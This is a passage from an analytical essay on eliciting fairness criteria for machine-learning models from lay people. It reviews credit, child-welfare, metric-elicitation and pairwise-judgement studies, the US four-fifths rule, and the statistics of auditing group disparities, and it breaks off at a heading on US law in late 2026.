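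However, the teams ranked the criteria differently. The first two gave priority to conditional statistical parity and kept the individual metrics as a backup, which the first team wanted to use when somebody complained. The third team put counterfactual fairness first. If women with steady jobs have less in savings than men with steady jobs, a model that ignores gender satisfies counterfactual fairness but may approve fewer of these women. The first two teams' order suggests that the lender should correct this gap, even if that means taking gender into account, while the third team's order suggests that it should not. Each team had also settled its own dispute by keeping the criteria that each side preferred, which leaves the hardest cases to whoever applies the result.

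Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people more freedom. Participants could examine fairness for any of the 20 features, pick a different metric for each or describe their own, and set a limit on the unfairness they would accept. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26, who produced 128 feature-metric pairs.

The 26 participants selected six features on average. They most often chose gender and foreign worker status (21 participants each), followed by age (20) and telephone (15). Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. One of them chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom metric for the purpose of the loan. The limits were strict, averaging 3% to 6% for the most common pairs of feature and metric, compared with 20% in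 a well-known US legal benchmark.

Counterfactual fairness was the most common choice, with 31 of the 128 pairs, and custom metrics came second with 28. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. The software may have contributed to this, because it showed each metric's strengths and limitations next to its definition, and participants may avoid a metric after reading that it is crude. Participants who picked another metric as the best did not necessarily reject demographic parity. In the group's third study, some participants used it as half of a combined criterion.

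Luo and colleagues concluded from what the 26 participants said while working that all of them understood the metrics. One participant they quote may not have. This person had combined consistency with counterfactual fairness and felt that if a model satisfied one, "another metric will also come true". But a model can ignore gender entirely and still approve one of two very similar applicants and reject the other, if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Ten of the 26 participants also changed their priorities during the session, after working with the metrics.

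The four people missing from the analysis thought a model was fair if it relied on the right information, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's existing credits, and did not judge its outcomes. Three others partly shared this approach and wanted to remove features such as gender or telephone from the training data. The software had no way to include such views, so the researchers left them out.

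### From sentences to formulas

In their third study, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let participants write criteria about the procedure as well. The sessions, with 18 new participants, lasted about 95 minutes. A researcher first explained the 20 features and which of them mattered most to the model. Participants then said in their own words what fairness meant to them. After that they saw cards explaining the eight metrics, and finally they built formal criteria with software and the researcher's help. They produced 47:

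| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied one of the eight metrics unchanged | 15 | 8 |
| Combined several of the metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Built a new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Set a rule about the procedure | 18 | 12 |

Participant P3 said that if people "all have similar characteristics, they should be treated the same", and chose consistency to express this. In the group's first study, the software computed consistency in a standard way, which works out as

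1 − average of |Ŷ − share of the five nearest applicants with Ŷ = 1|

where the average runs over all applicants. If one of an approved applicant's five nearest neighbours is rejected, that applicant adds 1/5 to the average. The formula matches the shape of P3's sentence, but someone still has to choose the measure of similarity. P3 also refused to set a single limit, because the acceptable level of unfairness should depend on how credit scores are distributed and on what a bank considers acceptable.

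Participant P6 said that for two otherwise identical people, "there shouldn't be any prediction difference if it's just based on gender". The resulting criterion has two conditions, and the model has to meet both:

- For each applicant, the prediction stays the same if the record says "male" instead of "female" or the reverse.
- P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man).

The first condition is counterfactual fairness in its simplest form, and it follows P6's sentence closely. The second is demographic parity, which the sentence does not mention. It may come from another remark, in which P6 worried about "a built-in bias against women", or from the metric cards. A model that ignores gender meets the first condition but fails the second whenever men and women differ in other features that affect the prediction, such as income. A lender that lowers the threshold for women to equalize approval rates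 then violates the first condition.

Like P6, participants joined the parts of all eight combined criteria with "and", so that every part had to be met, although the software also allowed alternatives ("either of these") and weights.

Three of the six new outcome metrics compare groups under extra conditions. Participant P7, for example, wanted foreign workers and others to have the same chance of a good rating among people with bad credit and a short loan. This is predictive equality restricted to short loans. The paper describes these loans as lasting up to one year, but its formula covers durations from 0 to 24, and the dataset records duration in months, so the formula includes loans of up to two years.

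Under the other three new metrics, the false negative rate must be low for all applicants together, so that few people with good credit get a bad rating. The researchers counted this as new because none of the cards listed it, although it is a standard measure of error. It does not compare groups, and a policy tuple could record it as a performance requirement.

Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric unchanged concerned a legally protected feature, one age and the other gender. The other 13 came from just six people, including participant P8, who applied equal opportunity to unskilled workers. The share of criteria about protected features, 13%, is close to what chance would produce. Only two of the 20 features in the dataset are legally protected in the researchers' classification, so a person who picked features blindly would choose a protected one 10% of the time. The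 low share is therefore not evidence that people care little about these features. Participants also dealt with gender in their combined criteria and procedural rules, and in *I think this is fair* it was among the most popular features. The result does show that people want protection for groups that the law does not mention, since 13 of the 18 participants defined such groups, which included people with more than two dependants.

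### Rules about what the model may use

Procedural rules were the largest category, with 18 of the 47 criteria. Ten of them ban certain features from the model. Participant P11 excluded gender, foreign worker status and telephone. The remaining eight control how much each feature contributes. Participant P16's rule, with w for a feature's weight in the model, reads:

- w(credit history) ≠ 0 and w(savings) ≠ 0
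- w(gender) = 0 and w(age) = 0
- w(credit history) > w(any other feature)

Participants distinguished between leaving gender out of the model and giving it no influence. One said that the model should receive gender but that gender "shouldn't contribute". A logistic regression makes the same predictions either way, because a feature with a weight of zero never changes the result. The distinction can still matter for auditing.

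P16's last condition has a technical flaw because the size of a weight depends on the units of the feature. If the lender records loan duration in years instead of months, the weight for duration becomes 12 times as large, and the model may fail the rule even though its predictions stay the same. The lender would first have to put all features on a common scale, which is another choice that P16 did not make.

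These rules also place no limit on outcomes. Eight of the 18 participants wrote outcome criteria as well as procedural ones. The policy tuple cannot properly record a rule such as "do not use the telephone", because the model either uses a feature or does not, so there is no disparity to limit.

It is hard to say how many people hold procedural views, because the number who report them depends on whether they get the chance. *EARN Fairness* offered no procedural option and reported no procedural choices. In *I think this is fair*, seven of 30 participants raised the idea although the software did not support it. The third study allowed procedural rules, and 12 of 18 participants wrote one. That study may have encouraged such rules, however, because the researchers explained the features and their importance before asking what fairness meant.

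### What a menu of two criteria would have lost

Demographic parity and equalized odds are two of the criteria that specialists use most. In *EARN Fairness*, one of the 18 participants ranked either of them first, and seven had neither among their top three. In *I think this is fair*, 10 of the 128 pairs used equalized odds on its own and none used demographic parity.

Of the 47 criteria in the third study, 24 would not have been on the menu (18 procedural rules and six new metrics). Combined criteria would have lost some of their parts. P6, for example, could have kept demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, the half that P6 had put into words.

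Nobody would have noticed the loss from the answers, because most participants would presumably have picked one of the two options and the lender would have recorded that choice as their preference.

A longer menu has drawbacks too. *I think this is fair* spent a good part of a two-hour session explaining eight metrics, and nine of the 26 participants still complained about the effort of understanding them. A simpler improvement would be to keep the short menu and add a "none of these" option with room for an explanation. The lender would then at least know how many people found none of the listed criteria suitable.

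### Weaknesses of the credit studies

The three studies share most of their researchers, the dataset and the type of model, so they do not confirm each other as independent studies would. They are also small. In the third study, 12 of the 18 participants wrote procedural rules. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 41% to 87% of the population doing so, and the researchers recruited through social media and a university rather than at random. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree, and Saha and colleagues found that education is associated with better understanding.

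This may partly explain why participants in the third study, in Glasgow, seemed to understand the criteria so much better. They averaged 89% on ten multiple-choice questions, compared with 53% in the second survey by Saha and colleagues. They had also spent an hour and a half with a researcher, while the survey took about 16 minutes. The two tests used different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but people can probably learn these criteria if somebody takes the time to teach them.

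The answers also depend on the dataset. Whether an applicant has a telephone was the fourth most popular feature in *I think this is fair* and appears in several of the procedural rules from the third study. A modern lender may not record this and might instead use location or spending data, and people could feel quite differently about those.

The metric cards may also have influenced the criteria people wrote. Participants in the third study first described fairness in their own words, but they saw the cards before they wrote anything formal, and 23 of the 47 criteria apply or combine metrics from the cards. Luo and colleagues say that in a pilot the cards helped people to understand without influencing what they wrote, but establishing that would require a comparison with people who never saw the cards.

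When the software could not express a participant's idea, the researchers turned it into a criterion and asked the participant to confirm it. The software did not support criteria based on overall accuracy or bans on features, which suggests that the researchers formulated about 13 of the 47 criteria this way. Participants who cannot write a formula themselves may struggle to notice that it is wrong. A second researcher who has not seen the formulas could check them by deriving criteria from the same recordings. If the results differ, some of the variety in the 47 criteria comes from the researchers' translations.

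### Child welfare

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) studied decisions about which reports of child abuse to investigate, where both kinds of error can do serious harm. Their work relates to a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make these decisions. They interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, for about 90 minutes each. Participants looked at invented cases and said whether a fair system should satisfy three criteria with respect to five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the gender of the alleged perpetrator.

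Equalized odds received support in 67% of the answers, demographic parity in 43% and unawareness (leaving the attribute out) in 42%. Twelve people answered for five attributes each, giving 60 answers per criterion, so demographic parity beat unawareness by a single answer, 26 to 25. Equalized odds has a firmer lead, but it rests on eight people supporting the criterion and four not, since each person gave the same answer about it for all five attributes.

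This result may not conflict with the credit studies, where demographic parity and equalized odds were unpopular, because the questions were different. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge each criterion, while the Glasgow group asked them to pick the best, and a criterion can be acceptable to many people without being anyone's favourite. The child welfare study also left out counterfactual fairness and conditional statistical parity, the two most popular first choices in *EARN Fairness*. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from these studies whether people want different things in child welfare and in lending.

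Support for unawareness depended on the attribute. Half of the participants wanted the system to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore the child's age, because many thought that very young children are at greater risk and cannot tell anyone what is happening. The participants also disagreed about how the system affects families. One argued that it should give priority to people of colour because they need help more. But a high-risk label can lead to an investigation and even the removal of a child, and critics of such systems object that Black children are over-represented in foster care. Two people could therefore both ask for equal treatment but want opposite corrections, if one sees the label as help and the other sees it as a threat.

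The most useful finding for translation is that "yes" and "no" did not have a fixed meaning, which Cheng and colleagues noticed from people's explanations. Some participants thought the question was whether equal rates of high-risk labels would be enough to make the system fair. Others thought it was whether a fair system must have equal rates, and a third group thought it was whether somebody should force the system to have them. One participant, who took the question in the first sense, wanted similar rates but thought it was "also okay" if they differed. Another also considered similar rates ideal but not essential, and answered "no" because he took the question in the second sense.

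The same happened with equalized odds. One participant rejected it because she did not want to reduce accuracy for any group. Another supported it but also said that accuracy should not fall. The tally puts them on opposite sides. Only the interviews show that both oppose making the system less accurate for one group in order to match another, which is the point that would matter most to an engineer.

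## Can a fairness criterion be inferred from choices instead of words?

In the child welfare interviews, two people who both opposed making a system less accurate for one group gave opposite answers about equalized odds. One way to avoid such misunderstandings is to show people two models or two decisions, ask which is fairer, and look for the formula that best predicts their answers. Respondents then do not need to know any definition of fairness.

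### Metric elicitation

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced this idea for prediction errors alone, under the name metric elicitation. It relies on comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate something on an absolute scale. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020), extended the method to fairness. They assume that each respondent judges models by a hidden score, where lower is better. For a lender with two groups of applicants, it has this form:

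score = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × |FPR_A − FPR_B| + b₂ × |FNR_A − FNR_B|)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the lender rejects. The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each type of error is, b₁ and b₂ represent how bad it is for the groups to differ in each rate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the gaps relative to the errors. The fairness part of the score measures departures from equal opportunity if b₁ is zero, and from equalized odds if both b₁ and b₂ are positive.

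Respondents only say which of two models they prefer. The method recovers the weights in three stages, choosing models for which part of the score drops out:

1. To find a₁ and a₂, it compares models that have the same error rates in both groups. The gaps are then zero, so only the errors can affect the answer.
2. To find b₁ and b₂, it gives one group a trivial rule, such as approving everybody, and varies the error rates of the other. This fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values disappear and the score becomes a simple weighted sum.
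3. To find λ, it gives one group coin-flip decisions and the other group error rates at least as high. Only one unknown is left, and a binary search can find it.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, but only with the logarithm of the precision, because the search keeps halving the range. Hiranandani and colleagues also allow for wrong answers, provided that respondents make them only when the two scores differ by less than some amount s. The error in the a weights is then at most

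C × √q × (t + √(s/ρ))

where q is the number of error rates in the score (two here), t is the width at which the search stops, ρ measures how far the models' error rates can vary, and C is a constant.

This guarantee covers hesitation between similar models, but not a respondent who misreads a chart and gets an easy question wrong. The method also requires many questions, about 550 for two outcomes and two groups and about 68,000 for five of each, by the formula that Hiranandani and colleagues give for their experiments. Their respondents were simulated. A real person might struggle to say which of two models is better when both are no better than a coin flip and a lender would never consider using either.

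The form of the score rules out some opinions in advance. In the lending example, the lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, but both groups have the same error rates, so the fairness part of the score is zero whatever the weights. Somebody who objects to the difference in approval rates wants demographic parity, which this score cannot express. The score also cannot express a firm limit, such as refusing any gap above ten points however accurate the model is, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in accuracy makes up for any gap.

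### A search for one weight

Suppose the lender already knows how to measure errors and gaps, and each model's score is (1 − λ) × error rate + λ × gap, with lower scores being better. Its current model has a 10% error rate and a 20-point gap. An alternative with x points more error and y points less gap is better if λ is greater than x / (x + y). The lender can choose x and y so that this break-even value falls in the middle of the remaining range for λ, and each choice between the two models then rules out half of that range.

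| Alternative offered | Break-even λ | Respondent prefers | Remaining range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% error, 15-point gap | 0.5 | the alternative | 0.5 to 1 |
| 16% error, 18-point gap | 0.75 | the current model | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 15% error, 17-point gap | 0.625 | the alternative | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, the lender knows that this respondent would accept between 1.7 and 3 points of extra error to remove one point of gap. Seven more answers would narrow the range for λ to a width of about 0.001.

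The search is fast because it never returns to a range it has ruled out, but this also means it can't recover from a wrong answer. If the respondent's true λ is 0.7 but they get the first question wrong, the range becomes 0 to 0.5. Later correct answers can raise the estimate only to 0.5, so the lender will conclude that the respondent accepts only one point of error per point of gap, when the true figure is 2.3. Repeating early questions would guard against this but make the survey longer.

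Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test with real people. Ten participants compared models for diagnosing cancer. The test did not divide patients into groups, and the only unknown was how much finding cancers mattered relative to avoiding false alarms. The method used four comparisons to halve the range of possible weights. The resulting weights implied that missing a cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the participant. In interviews, no participant could state such a ratio with full confidence, which supports asking for comparisons instead.

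The weights correctly predicted 73% to 100% of each participant's answers to 15 further questions. But all ten participants cared more about finding cancers, so a simple rule such as "choose the model that finds more cancers" might have done nearly as well. Ali and colleagues did not compare the weights with such a rule. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), which extends the method to more complex scores, also describes a ten-person study, but its results appear to come from the same participants. Neither paper tests whether people can make the comparisons between groups that the fairness version needs.

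### Which criterion predicts people's choices?

A researcher with a short list of candidate criteria can test which of them best predicts people's answers. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, did this with 100 online participants judging crime predictions and 100 judging skin cancer predictions. Each question showed ten invented people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

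Software chose each question from 9,262 possibilities. After each answer, it updated the probability of each of four criteria and picked the question most likely to tell them apart. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a criterion, compared with at least 600 chosen at random. The table shows the share of participants whom the software matched to a criterion with a probability above 80%.

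| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity (equal false negative rates) | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had expected equal error rates to fit people's choices best for crime, and equal accuracy to fit best for cancer. The result also looks like the opposite of what the credit studies found, where hardly anyone chose demographic parity from a list.

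One possible reason is that demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that people can check without looking at the true outcomes. Participants who just count how many women and men an algorithm labels as risky will match demographic parity, whether they do so out of principle or to save effort. One typical explanation, "It expected only black females to reoffend", does not mention who did reoffend. Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran a smaller version that calculated the disparities for participants. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The researchers describe both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is less than half and well below the original 73%. The effort of calculation probably explains part of the result, at least for cancer.

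*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes a more basic objection, that such experiments assume people are good judges of what is fair. Even a perfect match would show only which formula describes people's reactions.

Since both algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, the experiment could not show how much accuracy people would give up. A separate survey offered three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
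|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people preferred the accurate algorithm when it predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu symptoms. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people care more about accuracy, and less about equality, when the stakes are high. However, the equal algorithm is worse than the accurate one for both women and men, so people who reject it may still care a great deal about women's health. The shift also means a trade-off weight learned from flu predictions would not be valid for skin cancer.

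### A larger study with a different result

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, used a similar display in a 2022 survey of 837 online participants. Each participant made 20 choices, each between two hiring models. From each person's choices, they fitted seven weights, four for types of accuracy and three for fairness, and then sorted participants into five clusters. The two largest clusters, which together held 89% of participants, showed no clear preference for or against the fairness metrics. Only one cluster, of 22 people, prioritized demographic parity.

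The wording of the question may explain much of the difference from the earlier experiment. Yokota and Nakao asked which model was better, while Srivastava and colleagues asked which was more discriminatory, a question that directs attention to race and gender. The participants were also unusual, since 95% said they had experience developing machine learning models.

The weights are also doubtful, because twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap. The two large clusters differ mainly in that one values specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly rejects) and dislikes precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right), while the other does the reverse. But a false positive lowers both metrics, so they tend to move together. Giving specificity a high weight and precision a low one can then predict the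 answers about as well as doing the opposite. The clusters may therefore not reflect a real disagreement about fairness.

The "counterfactual fairness" weight has a misleading name. Yokota and Nakao measured this criterion as the share of all applicants who are both highly qualified and predicted by the model to be hired. A model can score well on it while treating equally qualified Black and white applicants differently, so a high weight mostly reflects a preference for hiring qualified people.

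### Feedback on single decisions

People can also judge individual decisions, and engineers can retrain the model on those judgments without naming any criterion. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) tested this, with the same Glasgow and Fujitsu researchers who ran the credit studies. In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes marking a model's loan decisions as fair or unfair, and could change how much each feature counted. When someone marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed it in the training data. Retraining on everyone's feedback barely changed the model. The approval rate of the less favoured gender rose from 76% to 77% of the other's, and accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points. Retraining alone could cause changes this small, and only a comparison with random marks could rule that out.

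Perhaps participants could not steer the model because they did not see the effects of their feedback. In the second study, 66 people saw how each mark changed accuracy and two measures of group disparity, and could undo their last mark. The researchers later combined everyone's feedback in one model. In the table, the approval ratio is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity.

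| | Before | Unfair marks only | Marks and feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Most of the ratios got worse, but that may not count as failure, because many participants may have been pursuing something other than what the ratios on the screen measured. Before the task, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, and only 25 chose a statement about disadvantaged groups.

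Reversing a decision is itself a translation of the word "unfair". A participant might think an applicant deserved rejection, but not for lacking a car. In the first study, 39 people changed the weight of car ownership, cutting it by more than half on average, while 28 changed the weight of gender. Taka and colleagues ask whether people were judging fairness or correctness, but consider the distinction unhelpful because it puts fair outcomes ahead of fair procedures. Participants also rated the task's mental demands as high, and some complained of too much information and too little time.

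### Judging pairs of people

Comparisons fit individual fairness more naturally, because "treat similar people alike" is a statement about pairs. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts find it much easier to say whether two people are equally deserving than how similar they are, though these judgements are subjective and noisy.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, turn these judgements directly into constraints. If a respondent says that Alice should be treated at least as well as Bob, the model must satisfy

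P(good outcome for Alice) + γ ≥ P(good outcome for Bob)

where γ is the permitted shortfall. "Treat them equally" adds the same condition in the other direction. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraints, without needing any general formula for fairness.

Jung and colleagues asked 43 students about 50 pairs of defendants each, using the COMPAS data. Meeting some students' constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, while others' could be met only by moving towards random predictions. The number of constraints explained part of this variation, but error rates still differed by up to eight percentage points among students who set about 16 each. The students were not affected by COMPAS, so Jung and colleagues present the results as a demonstration, not as policy advice.

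Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use people's judgments of whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and prove that their algorithm can recover a measure of similarity even when those judgments are inconsistent. The proof assumes a particular form of distance and that people judge more reliably the more the two distances differ. The method therefore infers the size of the distances from the consistency of the judgments. A more careful panel would produce larger distances, so a rule that limits differences in treatment by distance would allow larger differences, even though the panel never asked for that.

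Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separates the question of who is similar from how far their scores may differ. For the second question, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged 200 pairs of similar defendants from the COMPAS data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median acceptable gap was 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents when summarized one way, and 0.039 and 0.063 when summarized another. Opinions varied too much within each group for the medians to establish a difference between the two populations.

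Shah's results also show how little such limits can guarantee. Moving every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5 removed all observed violations. But everyone stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court using that threshold would make the same decisions. And because the constraints compare people only within a community, a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1 without violating any constraint.

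### Pooling the answers

A lender needs one model, so it has to combine answers from people who disagree. Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of respondents who want it and cap the total violation. When they let the algorithm choose which constraints to break, it matched the accuracy of an unconstrained model by violating about a quarter of them. Under this rule, breaking a constraint that only one person in 43 wants adds little to the total, even if that person is the only one who has noticed a real injustice. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging can also leave minority views with little influence.

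The three algorithms from the accuracy survey show how much the choice of algorithm can depend on the rule for combining people's preferences. Each algorithm's score is (1 − λ) × error rate + λ × gap in accuracy between women and men, and lower is better. The accurate algorithm is best for people with λ below 0.27, the middle one for those between 0.27 and 0.71, and the equal one for those above 0.71. Suppose 60 people have a λ of 0.2 and 40 have a λ of 0.9. A majority vote selects the accurate algorithm. Averaging the weights gives 0.48, which selects the middle algorithm, though it is nobody's first choice. It may be a good compromise, but we can't tell from the hundred sets of answers whether to compromise or let the majority decide.

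## Where do numerical limits on group disparity come from?

Respondents can choose between three algorithms, but a lender that keeps updating its model needs a limit on disparity that applies to every version. Specialists usually use an existing limit. According to Luo and colleagues, they either require a selection-rate ratio of at least 80%, which comes from US employment law, or accept a difference of up to 10% between groups. Most of the lay participants in *I think this is fair* set limits between 0 and 20%.

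### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other US agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines cover tests, interviews and other ways of choosing employees. Their four-fifths rule is in section 1607.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). An agency divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the result is below four-fifths, or 80%, the agency generally regards it as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantial disadvantage for the group.

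The rule has exceptions. A disparity smaller than its limit can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger disparity may not count if it is based on a small number of people, or if a recruitment drive has produced an unusual pool of applicants. For example, an employer that campaigns to attract women may hire more of them than before but also reject a larger share of those who apply.

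In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, the agencies explained that four-fifths was a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. The industrial psychologist Dan Biddle traces the number to a panel that advised California's employment regulator in the early 1970s. Some members wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%, a compromise that was not derived from the harm a disparity causes. The panel would have preferred a statistical test but doubted that the regulator's staff could run one.

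A ratio below four-fifths does not by itself make a hiring procedure illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on job discrimination, sets out three steps for a "disparate-impact" claim, which concerns a practice's effects rather than the employer's intention. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the four-fifths rule bears only on this step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

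When the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, held an exam for promotion to lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates did (32%). The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.54. Fearing a discrimination lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city had strong evidence of a disparity but not that it would lose on the later steps of such a lawsuit.

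Employers still had a reason to treat four-fifths as a pass mark, because keeping their ratio above 0.8 usually let them avoid a validation study, which tests whether a selection procedure predicts or reflects performance in the job. The Guidelines do not require such a study where there is no adverse impact. Validation studies are laborious. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) counted 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

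Software then dropped the later steps. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less, which a program can compute without any information about the job. Aequitas, the toolkit whose team designed the fairness tree, accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 by default and applies this range to error rates as well, although the four-fifths rule concerns only selection rates. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) objected to the whole practice in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*. Yet Luo and colleagues (2026) still gave the 80% ratio as an example of a legal mandate. The ratio has never been a mandate for lenders, because the Guidelines apply only to employment.

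### Differences and ratios

Whether a system passes can depend on whether the limit is a difference or a ratio:

| Selection rates | Difference | Five-point limit | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 2% | 4 points | pass | 0.33 | fail |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | fail | 0.89 | pass |

The first row might describe a sought-after job that one group is three times as likely as another to be offered. The second might describe a background check that most people pass.

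The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to one fifth of the higher rate, which is five percentage points when the higher rate is 25%. The rule is therefore stricter than a five-point limit when the higher rate is below 25% and more lenient when it is above 25%. In the lending example, a five-point limit would add at least 70 bad loans in group B. The four-fifths rule requires 62 fewer approvals in that group (448 instead of 510), so it would add at least eight bad loans.

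A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If 90% of one group and 80% of another pass a background check, 10% and 20% fail it, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be turned away. An employer who compares pass rates gets a ratio of 0.89, while a critic who compares failure rates gets 0.5. The difference is ten points either way, which is an advantage of using differences. But if a company hires 6% of applicants from one group and 2% from another, the difference is only four points even though the first group's rate is three times as high. An organisation that selects few people therefore needs a ratio as well.

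### What an audit can measure

An auditor sees a sample of decisions and has to estimate the model's long-run rates from it. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimated gap varies from sample to sample, is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is a group's selection rate and n the number of its members in the sample. With 200 people per group and rates near 50%, this comes to five points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ten points.

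Such a sample is too small to check a five-point limit. A model with the same long-run rate for both groups would fail about three audits in ten, and a model with a true gap of ten points would pass about one in six. To rule out a true gap of more than five points, an auditor would need about 770 people per group if the observed gap were zero, and about 4,800 per group if it were three points.

Ratios are especially unreliable when selection rates are low. If 10 of 200 people in each group get a job, the observed ratio is 1, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.3. In an example from the agencies that issued the Guidelines, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not infer adverse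 impact from such figures alone.

A larger sample does not help if it is unrepresentative. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 auditors who each used their own set of online comments to test whether a language model flagged comments as toxic equally often for two groups. When the sets were similar, the middle 90% of the estimated gaps spanned 14 percentage points. When the sets differed widely, the span was 181 points, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up all the auditors' counts before calculating the gap solves this problem, but only if the auditors are honest. In a similar simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a true gap of 23 points appear to be within the limit. Biswas and colleagues leave the choice of limit to whoever commissions the audit.

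### Statistical significance

Some auditors use a significance test instead of a fixed limit. They assume that the long-run rates are equal and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. By convention, they call the gap significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time, which for large samples means a gap of more than about two standard errors. This 5% is a probability, not a limit of five percentage points on the gap.

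The result of a significance test depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap. In New Haven, the gap between white and Black candidates for lieutenant was about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance, although the ratio of pass rates was only 0.54. Adding the 15 Hispanic candidates, three of whom passed, to the Black candidates raises the gap to 2.8 standard errors. A bank with 100,000 applicants per group that approves 50% of one and 49.5% of the other has a significant gap, although the ratio of approval rates is 0.99. Relying only on a significance test would therefore penalize large organisations for trivial gaps and excuse serious gaps in small ones. The agencies said they relied mainly on the four-fifths rule because of the problem with small organisations.

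Suppose an auditor checks 200 men and 200 women, and finds that the lender approved 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The lender's result depends on the test:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | ratio of 0.84 | pass |
| Five-point limit on the observed gap | 8 points | fail |
| No significant gap at the 5% level | 1.6 standard errors | pass |
| Whole 95% interval within five points | −2 to 18 points | fail |

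The last two tests differ in who bears the risk of a small sample. If the lender passes unless someone proves a gap, it benefits from having little data. If it passes only after showing that the gap is small, it has to collect enough data to do so. Applicants would presumably prefer the second test, but a small lender might be unable to pass it.

### US law in late 2026

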